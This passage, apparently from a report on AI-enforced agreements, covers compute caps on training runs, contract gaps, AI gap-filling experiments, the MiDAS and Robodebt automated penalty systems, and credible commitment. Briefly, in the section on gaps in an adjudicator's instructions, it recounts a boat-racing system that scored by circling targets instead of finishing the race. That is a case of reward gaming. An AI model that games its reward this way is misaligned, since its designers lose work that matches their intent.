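A party that wins an arbitration may still need a court to collect the money. Under the New York Convention, courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards from abroad, with some exceptions. Akin expects a losing party might argue that an award drafted by AI was not "made by arbitrators", as the Convention requires, or that enforcing it would violate public policy. The human signature on the Association's awards weakens the first argument but may not eliminate it. An award made by an AI system alone would be much more open to challenge. These objections threaten the training cap less than an ordinary arbitration, because the program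 already holds both stakes and can pay out without a court's help. If A thought the verdict was invalid, A would have to persuade a court with power over B, or over whoever controlled the program, to order the money returned.

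## Unforeseen cases and the gaps in contracts

An adjudicator deciding whether a two-stage run counts as one run or two is interpreting words that A and B chose, but in some cases those words provide no answer. Suppose the cap is again 100 units of computing power per training run, and A then develops a model that never stops training, because it learns a little from every task it does for customers. Each update uses a thousandth of a unit, and a year's updates add up to 150 units. Counting each update as a separate run would permit any amount of training by this method, while counting all of a model's updates as one run would mean that every such model eventually breaks the cap, however slowly it learns. A and B chose neither rule, because both assumed that training ended before a model was deployed.

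### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would state what each party must do in every case that could arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes writing one as routinely impossible and notes that even a contract that looks complete may not be. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

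Limited foresight explains the gap over continual training, but gaps have other causes too. Drafting takes time and money, so parties leave out events that seem unlikely. They also leave out terms that depend on facts they could not prove to an outsider. B might learn from A's former employees that A trains its models continually, yet have no evidence an adjudicator would accept. Some gaps are deliberate. Negotiators who cannot agree on a precise duty may settle for "reasonable care" and hope the question never comes up, or they may prefer to decide it later, when they know more. A party may also keep quiet to protect a secret. If A was already working on continual training when it signed, asking for a clause about it would have revealed that work to B.

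The cap makes such gaps more likely to matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic work on jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, encourages them to neglect whatever the tests leave out. Similarly, if A loses a stake for doing large training runs, A has an incentive to find methods that the definition of a run does not cover.

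AI systems could make detailed agreements easier to draft. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi expect that states will be able to write much more detailed treaties because AI agents can search long documents. These treaties could include rules that apply only if a particular technology appears. But they add that longer texts may contain more ambiguities and contradictions. Current models are also not very good at planning for surprises. In the catering negotiation game that Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues studied, models left out useful contingency clauses unless the prompt asked for them. In one highly unpredictable version, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides.

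### Who decides the open cases

Someone has to decide the cases that a contract leaves open, a power called residual control. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1988, studied who should hold it. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarize the theory, the parties jointly gain most if control goes to the one whose earlier decisions, among those that no contract can specify, have the greater effect on their joint profit.

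Suppose A must spend 7 on research before it can train models continually. The method will then be worth 12 to A. Assume for now that it does B no harm. The research is too open-ended for a contract to require or reward. If A decides how the cap applies to new methods, it will permit its own and gain 5, so it does the research. If B decides, it can withhold permission until A pays for it. By then A has already spent the 7, so if they split the 12 equally, A loses 1. A foresees this and never starts. B might likewise spend 4 on a smaller version of the method worth 6. B would gain 2 if it had control and lose 1 if it had to split the 6 with A. The joint gain is therefore 5 if A has control, compared with 2 if B does.

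This result is a problem for an agreement on restraint, because if A decided the open cases, it could also permit methods that harm B and would have a strong incentive to develop them. A neutral adjudicator would avoid this and would not demand a share of the 12, but A would have to guess how it would rule. If a refusal were final, A would do the research only if it thought the chance of permission was at least 58 percent. If A could still buy B's consent after a refusal, again for half of the 12, a 17 percent chance would be enough.

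The freedom to bargain after a ruling therefore matters a great deal when the adjudicator is an AI system. If a program carries out the system's rulings at once and A and B cannot waive them, A and B have given up all residual control. In practice, some of that control passes to whoever can instruct, retrain or replace the system. Giving a human panel the right to overrule the system might change little. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a 1997 model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to decide in practice. A panel that did not understand continual training well enough to question a ruling would have only formal authority.

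### The adjudicator's instructions have gaps too

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly argue that people who instruct an AI system face the same problem as people who write a contract. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score highly by circling the targets without ever finishing the race. The reward matched its designers' wishes only in the situations they had imagined.

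| Why a contract has a gap | Why an AI system's instructions have one |
|---|---|
| The parties did not think of a case | The designers did not think of a side effect |
| Drafting more terms cost too much | Further engineering cost too much |
| Nobody could prove the relevant fact to a court | Nobody knew how to teach the system the relevant goal |
| The parties planned to renegotiate | The designers planned to revise the instructions |

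An AI adjudicator that decides cases the agreement doesn't cover relies on instructions that are incomplete too. If they tell it to "protect the purpose of the cap", somebody still has to decide whether that purpose is to limit computing power, to limit what models can do, or to keep A and B level.

People cope with incomplete instructions by relying on the law and customs around them. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a worker whose contract pays only for carrying boxes across a room will still walk around a vase in the way. The worker knows that breaking it would bring a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience, so the contract contains an implied term against doing so. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone could write all such norms into a machine, since even the right treatment of a vase depends on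 whether it is sacred or whether the boxes contain urgent medical supplies. They suggest building systems that can consult a community's norms as people do.

Language models have since learned a great deal about those norms, and most would probably avoid breaking the vase. Continual training is a harder case because developers have no settled custom for it, and rivals in different countries may not share a community whose customs could fill the gap.

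### Recovering a hidden term

An adjudicator could instead work out what the parties would have written. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well people and AI models do this. They hid one clause of a real contract, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked the people and models to use the rest of the contract to choose the correct outcome from four options. Because they knew what the clause said, they could mark the answers right or wrong, which is rarely possible in research on legal interpretation.

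The main test used three contracts from American court files, with disputes that Arbel and Hoffman wrote themselves:

- A booking agency arranged a concert for the rapper Polo G. In the dispute, the performer cancels after a fall. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission anyway, unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.
- An injured worker hired lawyers for a share of whatever he recovered. In the dispute, he accepts $60,000 from his employer the next day without telling them. The hidden clause entitled them to their full fee.
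- Milo's Tea Company agreed to buy all its bottles of certain types from one manufacturer. In the dispute, it predicts that it will need 110,000 more, then refuses to take them. The hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for bottles it had made because of a forecast.

The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six AI models that each took the test 20 times. Guessing would have scored 25 percent. The public scored 55 percent, the students slightly more, and the lawyers and judges 59 percent. The models averaged 88 percent. GLM 5.1 was the weakest model at 70 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes.

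A follow-up question covered the details of the hidden clause. The models answered both questions correctly 54 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for people. In 84 attempts to price the unwanted bottles, no model realized that the manufacturer could choose between the current price and the cost of materials and storage. In 81 of those attempts, the model chose the price listed elsewhere in the contract. An AI judge of the cap might rely on the number 100 in the same way, even where it no longer measures anything useful.

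Models could have scored well by knowing what such contracts usually contain, without learning anything from the particular text. Arbel and Hoffman therefore varied the test:

| What the models saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| The three original contracts, with one clause hidden in each | 88% |
| The same contracts rewritten to favor the other side | 60% |
| Only the title of each contract | 68% |
| 119 recent commercial contracts, with one clause hidden in each | 87% |
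| Those of the 119 whose hidden clause was conventional | 94% |
| Those of the 119 whose hidden clause reversed the convention | 60% |

The models scored 68 percent from titles alone, which suggests that they relied heavily on general expectations. Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to these expectations; the rest came from the text. For the unusual concert contract, accuracy without the text fell almost to the level of guessing. The models are unlikely to have succeeded by remembering the contracts, because companies filed 112 of the 119 after two of the models had finished training, and those two did equally well on them.

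The comparison with people is less reliable than the models' own scores. It used only three contracts, and the lawyers were a small group recruited through personal connections. Long documents are also tiring to read in an online survey. No people took the larger test, and an AI model wrote its questions. In a further test with yes-or-no questions, Arbel and Hoffman separately analyzed disputes that other models had mostly got wrong without seeing the contract. Adding the contract raised accuracy on those disputes from 26 to 49 percent, which is no better than chance.

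### What the experiment can prove

The experiment shows that a contract often contains enough evidence to reconstruct a term the parties agreed on. Reconstructing it is useful when they reached an understanding but didn't write it down, or would obviously have agreed if they had thought of the question. Arbel and Hoffman guess that most live disputes are of these kinds, but they give no count.

Arbel and Hoffman also concede that hiding a clause is different from never having written one. The parties wrote the rest of the document with the clause in it, so other provisions may refer to or depend on it. The concert contract, for example, states elsewhere that a cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission. A and B's agreement contains no such traces of a rule on continual training. Arbel and Hoffman reserve the term "true gaps" for matters the parties knew they disagreed about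 and left open. They accept that in these cases there is no common intention to recover. The same is true of an event that nobody imagined, if the parties would have disagreed about it. A model would still answer, perhaps confidently, but there would be no hidden clause to check its answer against.

### What could justify a ruling

An adjudicator that predicts what A and B would have agreed can claim to be carrying out their wishes. The cap is meant to give both developers time to test and secure their models, which supports counting continual training in some way but doesn't determine the limit. Suppose A would have rejected any limit below 80 units a year, and B any limit above 200. They could have settled on any number in between, depending on how well each bargained. If the adjudicator picks 120, it has made a choice for them, even if every available AI adjudicator would pick the same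 number. Prediction can therefore justify ruling out answers that one side would never have accepted, but not choosing among the rest.

The adjudicator has a better claim to make that choice if the parties consented beforehand. Arbel and Hoffman suggest a "choice of model" clause, which would name the model at signing, as Rizner's model of record does, and fix how the parties will question it. A and B could then ask the model about possible gaps before signing and write their own rule wherever they disliked the answer. If they left the text unchanged, that might count as accepting the model's answers. But Arbel and Hoffman note that a party may keep quiet about an answer it dislikes because objecting could prevent a deal. And A and B could ask only about the cases they thought of, which would not have included continual training.

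By consenting to the model, A and B therefore consent to a procedure whose results neither can foresee. This is reasonable when the possible loss is small. For instance, they might let the model adjust the limit by up to 10 percent to allow for new methods, but not decide whether an entire method is exempt. They would also have to choose between a fixed version of the model and its successors. Arbel and Hoffman think that a clause naming a model without a version should include later versions, as contracts that refer to industry rules often do. A and B would then be agreeing to have disputes decided by a model that doesn't exist yet. A fixed version is easier to examine, but its only information about continual training would be what the parties gave it.

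Public law offers a justification that doesn't depend on what A and B wanted. American courts may supply a missing term that is reasonable in the circumstances and, where the parties had reached no agreement, look to community standards of fairness. This lets a court consider outsiders, such as when both developers might agree to exempt continual training although the public would bear much of the risk from an unsafe model. But a court gets its authority to decide what is fair from a political community, and an AI system chosen by two companies lacks that authority.

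Arbel and Hoffman want judges, not models, to decide cases, partly because people expect a human to make and defend such decisions. Each side would submit a model's prediction as evidence and disclose the model, version, prompt and settings so that the other side could run its own test. A judge would then decide and give reasons. A similar division of roles seems right for continual training. Models could help show which limits A and B might have accepted, but someone with authority from the parties or the public should choose among them.

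### How treaties deal with gaps

If A and B were states and the cap were a treaty, the adjudicator would start from established rules. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of its purpose. They must also consider later agreements between the parties, how the parties have applied the treaty, and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still obscure or the result absurd, they may turn to the negotiating records. According to Maas and Olasunkanmi, these rules bind even states that never joined the Convention, because the rules are also customary law.

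The rules of interpretation settle more of the continual training case than the word "run" does alone. Under the principle of effectiveness, an interpreter should prefer a reading that lets the treaty achieve its purpose over one that defeats it. Treating each tiny update as a separate run would make the cap meaningless, so the interpreter should add the updates together. But the principle does not determine the period over which to add them. A's training exceeds the cap if counted over a year (150 units) but not if counted over six months (75 units).

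Maas and Olasunkanmi find nothing in the Convention that excludes AI systems as interpreters. They would let a state's AI agents interpret a treaty to control their own conduct, but these interpretations would not bind anyone else. If A's agents counted updates over six months and B's over a year, each state could follow its own reading and accuse the other of cheating. Evidence of the treaty's meaning could also be hard to find or trust. Negotiating records are often scattered or closed to the public, and a state could plant false evidence of how the parties had applied the treaty. An official digital archive would help with both problems.

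States can also write special rules of interpretation into a treaty and set up a body to apply them. A rule might define computing power as the total over twelve months, whatever the method. Maas and Olasunkanmi want independent human experts to make the final decisions on interpretation. Such a body could settle what a term means for both states' agents, but it would need a clear mandate to set a limit that the states had never discussed.

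### Returning the question to the parties

The adjudicator could instead say that the agreement does not cover continual training and ask A and B to settle the matter, amending the terms if necessary. This leaves residual control with them, but someone still has to decide whether A may use the method while they negotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the original contract sets the terms on which the parties negotiate a new one, so this interim rule affects the bargain.

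Now suppose the method is worth 12 to A and costs B 5. If A may use it in the meantime, A has no reason to settle, and B loses 5. If A may not, it has to offer B at least 5 for permission, and B may hold out for nearly 12. Both should still prefer a deal to none, but the talks could fail if either misjudges how far the other will go. If the method cost B 20, an interim ban would keep A from using it, because B would want at least 20 for permission, which is more than the method is worth to A. Under interim permission, B would have to pay A more than 12 to stop. A ban is therefore the safer interim rule when the harm could be large or irreversible, though it gives B a reason to claim that every new method falls into a gap in the contract. A time limit, after which a human panel would decide, would reduce what either side could gain by stalling.

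An AI adjudicator would also have to recognize when it had reached a gap in the contract. Disagreement between several models is a useful warning sign, and Arbel and Hoffman recommend closer scrutiny when it occurs. All six models chose the right answer on 87 of their 119 contracts. But on two others, all six chose the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to prompt anyone to ask the parties.

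## Penalties carried out before anyone reviews them

If an AI adjudicator misses a gap in the agreement, it will still issue a ruling, and a program can carry out that ruling within seconds. The harm from a mistaken ruling depends partly on whether anyone checks it before the penalty or only afterwards.

Suppose software flags A for exceeding the cap on training runs. If review comes first, the program holds A's stake of 20 until a panel confirms the breach. If the penalty comes first, the program pays out the stake immediately, and A can ask the panel to order its return. A panel that never made mistakes would reach the same result either way, but the order determines who bears the costs in the meantime and what happens if nobody asks for a review.

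### What the order changes

If the penalty comes first and the review takes two years, an innocent A goes without its 20 for that long. This costs it about 2 if it could have earned 5 percent a year. A also has to start the proceedings and pay for them, which is worthwhile only if

wP > c,

where P is the penalty, w the chance of winning it back and c the cost of trying. With an 80 percent chance of winning and a cost of 3, A would contest a penalty of 20 but not one of 3. A system that penalizes first can therefore collect many small wrongful penalties without anyone objecting.

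The burden of proof also tends to move from the accuser to A. If a review has to happen before the penalty, the accuser must justify it, so a lack of evidence helps A. Once the penalty has been carried out, A usually has to show why it should get its money back. The panel could still make the accuser prove its case, but if A doesn't ask for a review in time, the penalty stands however weak the evidence is.

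Putting the burden on the accused is sometimes reasonable. B cannot see A's computing logs, so the agreement could require A to produce them. This would be unfair if A had no reason to keep the logs, or if the accuser could have obtained the same facts more easily.

American constitutional law requires a hearing before some kinds of property can be taken. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) lists among its precedents a Supreme Court ruling against taking part of a debtor's wages before judgment without a prior hearing. In other cases, the Court weighs the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest.

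### What a machine can take, and what it can give back

A later ruling can undo some penalties much more completely than others:

| Lever | What the machine does | What a later ruling can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Held funds | Pays out A's stake | The loss of the money, unless the program has destroyed it or the recipient has spent it |
| Accounts and income | Takes money from a bank account, wages or a tax refund | The loss of the money, but not an eviction that followed from it |
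| Access to services | Suspends A's account with a cloud provider | The suspension, but not the loss of customers who have left |
| Devices | Locks a car or a phone | The lock, but not a missed emergency call |
| Computing power | Stops a training run | The stop, if A saved a copy of the run, but not the lost time |

Reversibility also depends on how soon the ruling comes and who is waiting for it. A large developer can do without 20 for longer than most people can do without a month's wages.

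### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The best-documented systems that penalized people before any review are those governments used against benefit claimants. These systems predate language models and applied fixed rules, and the claimants had not agreed to them. The systems' error rates therefore do not predict how well a current AI system would judge A and B, who would have chosen their adjudicator. The systems are better evidence of what happens to errors when the penalty comes before review.

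Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find and punish fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarized how the system worked according to the people suing over it:

1. MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period. It then flagged a discrepancy even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some weeks.
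2. It sent an online questionnaire, often to an account the person no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. The questionnaire did not explain the suspicion.
3. It treated silence, or certain multiple-choice answers, as proof of intentional fraud.
4. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and could seize tax refunds and wages.
5. The person had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline.

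Someone accused over $3,000 in benefits would owe $15,000 plus interest. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, said she discovered a 2014 finding only when she applied for benefits again in 2015, and that she lost her home as a result. Another said she had to file for bankruptcy.

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93 percent in the first 22,427 computer-decided cases that the state reviewed. The final review, which Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes, covered all 62,784 fraud findings since October 2013 that nobody had appealed:

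| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly flagged an overpayment but had wrongly attributed it to intentional fraud, which was the justification for the fourfold penalty. Findings that involved an investigator were reversed far less often, though those cases may have been different to begin with. Their reversal rate was still 44 percent, which is very high for findings that a person had supposedly checked.

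The state began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017. Compensation took longer, partly because it was unclear whether anyone could claim it. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for such violations if state law gave them no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). By then, those affected had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

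### Australia's Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used a similar rule to recover welfare payments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, often a full year, and compared the result with the person's fortnightly reports. A student might earn A$2,000 per fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. The software would average this to A$1,000 per fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, even though each report was correct.

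Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so average earnings could not prove a debt. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

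A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials received internal advice in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal sent to the Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The commission also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

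The people accused had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to force people to respond online. In pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. By January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had dealt with.

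The government refunded the money and settled a class action for A$112 million in 2021. The royal commission later made public documents that supported a further claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of payments for individually assessed claims, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

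### Why the errors lasted

Both systems used average income as a rough proxy for the fact that mattered. A proxy can help officials decide whom to investigate. Before Robodebt, Australian officials used mismatches with tax records to select about 20,000 files a year, then contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt treated the same kind of mismatch as sufficient proof unless the person could explain it, and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week.

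Few people appealed, so the errors were hard to see. In Michigan, appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases, about 7 percent of the total. Even if every appeal had succeeded, an estimate of MiDAS's error rate based on successful appeals would have been about 7 percent. But the final review reversed about 70 percent of the findings that nobody had appealed.

A successful appeal did not necessarily help anyone else. Australian tribunal members set aside some debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those debts as instructed but kept using averaging for everyone else, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

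A language model could read payslips and ask follow-up questions, which should make the proxy less crude. But it would not by itself reach people who had moved or make officials apply the lesson of one appeal to similar cases.

### False alarms when breaches are rare

Even a fairly accurate system can punish more innocent people than guilty ones. Imagine that it makes 1,000,000 checks, 1 percent of which concern a real breach. It detects 95 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other cases:

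| | Real breach | No breach |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized | 9,500 | 19,800 |
| Not penalized | 500 | 970,200 |

About 68 percent of the 29,300 penalties are wrongful, because innocent cases outnumber breaches by 99 to 1. If 20 percent of the cases were breaches, the same system would issue 190,000 correct penalties and 16,000 wrongful ones, so only 8 percent would be wrongful. With breaches at 1 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent to reduce the wrongful share to 10 percent.

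To review cases before any penalty, people would need to check only the 29,300 that the system flags out of the million. At half an hour each, this would take about eight people a year. If the reviewers caught 90 percent of the false alarms and mistakenly cleared 5 percent of the real breaches, 1,980 wrongful penalties and 9,025 correct ones would remain. If the penalties came first and one in ten of the wrongly penalized appealed successfully, 17,820 wrongful penalties would stand.

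The cap on training runs involves only two developers, but software might check every large computing job. If it checks 1,000 jobs a year with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and errors are independent, an honest A would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false finding each year. The parties therefore need to base the stake on the chance of a false finding over the whole year, not in a single check.

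### When waiting costs more

One strong reason to penalize first is that some breaches are over before a review can finish. If an oversized run takes three months and the panel needs six, A will have its new model before the ruling, and perhaps a lead that no penalty can take away. People who expect a penalty may also empty their accounts before the review ends.

Delay also gives the parties time to negotiate a way out of the penalty. If A's forfeited stake would go to an outsider, B gains nothing when it is collected. A could offer B 5 to drop the case, and the breach would then cost A 5 instead of 20. A program that acted at once would leave no time for such an offer, but the effect on deterrence also depends on how free the parties are to revise the agreement.

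Slow enforcement can also hurt the accused. Robodebt's victims could have produced last month's payslips much more easily than ones from five years earlier. This is a reason to question people promptly, but it doesn't justify penalizing them before they can answer.

The justification for acting before review is weak for a stake, since the program already holds the money and A cannot hide or spend it. It is much stronger for computing power, because an unlawful run gets closer to completion every day.

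### Freezing, smaller penalties and compensation

For a training run, the program could pause the work during the review instead of ending it. Let r be the chance that the alarm is correct, H the harm if a forbidden run continues, and D the cost of pausing a permitted one. A pause is worthwhile if

rH > (1 − r)D.

In the false-alarm example, r is about 0.32. If H is 30 and D is 3, the pause prevents an expected harm of about 9.7 and causes an expected harm of 2, so it is worthwhile even though most alarms are false. Deleting the model might do an innocent A 40 units of harm instead of 3. The expected harm would then be 27, which is far too much to justify deleting it before a review. A pause also does more harm the longer it lasts, so it should end automatically unless the panel extends it. Even a short freeze may do as much damage as a seizure to somebody who needs the money for rent.

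The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to. This would protect people who object, but not those who never make contact, who were the majority in the pilots. A rule that silence does not count as an admission is more important for them. Michigan has since outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified.

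Penalties could also start small and increase only after a person has confirmed the breach. In Michigan, the fourfold penalty applied from the first finding. The official in charge told the Associated Press (2017) that her agency could not lower it on its own because the law fixed the amount. The disadvantage of small penalties is that few people find them worth contesting, so an appeal should cost almost nothing.

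Compensation for errors can make an accuser more careful if the accuser pays it. If B had to cover A's costs and pay a fixed sum for each failed accusation, B would have less reason to send the adjudicator many weak ones. In Michigan, the agency's supervisors paid nothing personally. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), an appeals court ruled in their favor because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

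Money is also a poor remedy for some of the harm. Under the Australian settlement, people who repaid wholly unlawful debts can receive A$1,750 without proving any loss, or claim up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. If a mistaken penalty could cause this kind of harm, refunding it later is not an adequate substitute for reviewing it before it is carried out.

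## Credible commitment against the freedom to revise

Others can rely on a promise because whoever made it cannot drop it when it becomes inconvenient. But this also keeps bad terms in force when a clause is badly drafted or doesn't account for a new training method. A panel that can reverse mistaken penalties could also reverse deserved ones, and a developer that expects leniency has less to fear from breaking its promise.

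*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), explains why someone would give up the freedom to change their mind. "The power to constrain an adversary", he wrote, "may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer wants a house for $16,000 but would pay up to $20,000. The seller knows the buyer would pay more, so he holds out for a higher price. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by making his own options worse.

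The philosopher Jon Elster studied people who bind themselves against their own later wishes. His model was Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would lure him onto the rocks. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas until the ship had passed. A developer may deposit a stake both to reassure its rival and to restrain its own managers if commercial pressure later tempts them to break the cap on training runs.

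### What review does to deterrence

Without review, developer A keeps the cap if (p − q)S is at least g, where S is the stake, g the gain from a breach, and p and q the chances that a guilty and an innocent developer lose the stake. Now suppose that a panel reviews every penalty. Let d be the share of deserved penalties that it cancels and w the share of wrongful ones. A guilty developer then loses its stake with probability p(1 − d) and an innocent one with probability q(1 − w), so A keeps the cap if

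S[p(1 − d) − q(1 − w)] ≥ g.

In the running example, S is 20, p is 0.8, q is 0.1 and g is 12:

| Review | d | w | Left side of the condition | Average loss of an honest developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Discerning | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14.2 | 0.2 |
| Indiscriminate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 1 |

The discerning panel lets off one guilty developer in ten, yet the deterrent becomes slightly stronger because keeping the cap is now much safer. The indiscriminate panel has the same effect as halving the stake, which leaves a deterrent of 7, well short of the 12 that A could gain. A and B could restore the deterrent by raising the stake to about 34.3, but this would tie up twice as much money as they would need without a panel, and honest developers would be no better protected.

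Review strengthens the deterrent only if the panel's chance of cancelling a wrongful penalty (w) is more than p/q times its chance of cancelling a deserved one (d). Here, p/q is about eight. A less discerning panel can still be worth having. If it cancels 90 percent of wrongful penalties, A will still keep to the cap as long as the panel cancels no more than about 24 percent of deserved ones.

How much credibility a promise loses by being open to revision therefore depends on who can revise it and how well they tell good reasons for revision from bad ones. Good judgment alone is not enough, because a panel appointed by A's government might recognize every wrongful penalty and still cancel most of the deserved penalties against A.

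### Exit by one party and revision by all

A has the strongest interest in releasing itself for bad reasons. If it could withdraw whenever it liked, it would collect its stake the day before starting a run over the cap, and the stake would deter nothing. A change that also needs B's consent is much less dangerous. B may agree to raise the cap if better methods have made it pointlessly low, but not just to let A get ahead. To bind A and B to each other, an agreement only has to stop either one from leaving alone, and it can let them revise anything together. If a third developer, C, joins, all three have to consent to changes. Otherwise A and B could outvote C and loosen the cap in a way that harms it.

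But consent does not always show that both sides benefit. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) discusses an American case from the early 1900s. The Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season plus two cents per salmon. Once in Alaska, the fishermen refused to fish unless the company raised the $50 to $100, and it agreed. The raise may have been reasonable if the work had turned out to be harder than the fishermen expected. If they were only exploiting the money the company had already spent bringing them there, it was what economists call a hold-up. One court enforced the new wage, and a higher court refused to. Later research found evidence for both views. The fishermen may have honestly thought that the company's nets were inadequate, but they had also met others in Alaska who earned twice as much.

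A could threaten to break the cap unless B agreed to a higher limit for A alone. The threat is believable only if A would gain by carrying it out, and a large enough stake removes that gain. Preventing either party from leaving alone therefore also makes a joint revision more likely to benefit both.

### Penalties that both sides would rather drop

Joint revision can still undermine a promise when the injured party gains nothing from the penalty. If A's stake would go to an outsider, A can pay B 5 to drop the case, as in the example of slow enforcement. Because A can foresee this, it expects a breach to cost 4 on average instead of 16, and it breaks the cap to gain 12. Each waiver makes sense to the parties at the time, but expecting waivers removes the deterrent, which contract theorists call the problem of renegotiation.

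A house buyer can try to commit to paying no more than $16,000 by betting a third person that he won't, but Schelling noticed that the bet can be renegotiated. The seller could offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third person with nothing. A forfeited bet is only a transfer, so whoever would receive the money can give up the claim to it. If everyone with an interest can join the negotiation, the bet changes nothing. Schelling suggested betting with many people, who would be expensive to bring together. He also imagined institutions whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

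Paying the stake to B would also solve the problem, because B would want about 20 to waive a payment of 20. But B would then profit from false findings against A, so it might try to provoke the penalty. The developers have to choose between that risk and a penalty that they might agree to cancel.

Holden and Malani propose making the penalty for breach impossible to waive. They note that parties often renegotiate agreed damages after a breach, and that courts tend not to enforce penalties larger than the actual loss, although such penalties deter best. They argue that a smart contract on a blockchain can impose damages that neither the parties nor a court can undo, but concede that governments could ban such contracts. Both had consulted for a blockchain startup when they wrote this. Their claim is most convincing when the program pays the money to an outsider or destroys it, because an injured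 party who receives the money can hand it back in a separate deal.

A and B could also agree that they can jointly change the limit for later runs, but that only a reviewer with nothing to gain can cancel a penalty for a run that has already happened. This would let them correct bad terms without letting them bargain over past penalties.

Agreements without a stake have a similar weakness. In the repeated game, both developers would rather forgive a breach than break the cap permanently, and if A expects forgiveness, the threat won't deter it. They could instead agree that if A breaches, it must keep the cap for a year while B may break it. A would get 2 that year and B would get 32, so B would not want to forgive. A would accept the punishment because refusing would only restart the year. A gains 12 from the breach and loses 18 a year later, which deters it if its discount factor is at least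 two-thirds. The original threat required a discount factor of only one-half, but A had less reason to believe that B would carry it out.

### Promises to outsiders and to oneself

Sometimes a promise protects people who are not parties to the agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI system that commits itself to erasing any private information it receives, which people cannot do because they can't forget at will. This commitment would do little to protect a patient if the hospital and the system's owner could agree to cancel it. Only the patient should be able to release them from it. A cap on training runs is harder because it also protects the public, and nobody can ask every member of the public for consent. A regulator or court would have to consent on the public's behalf, and the parties would have to trust its judgment.

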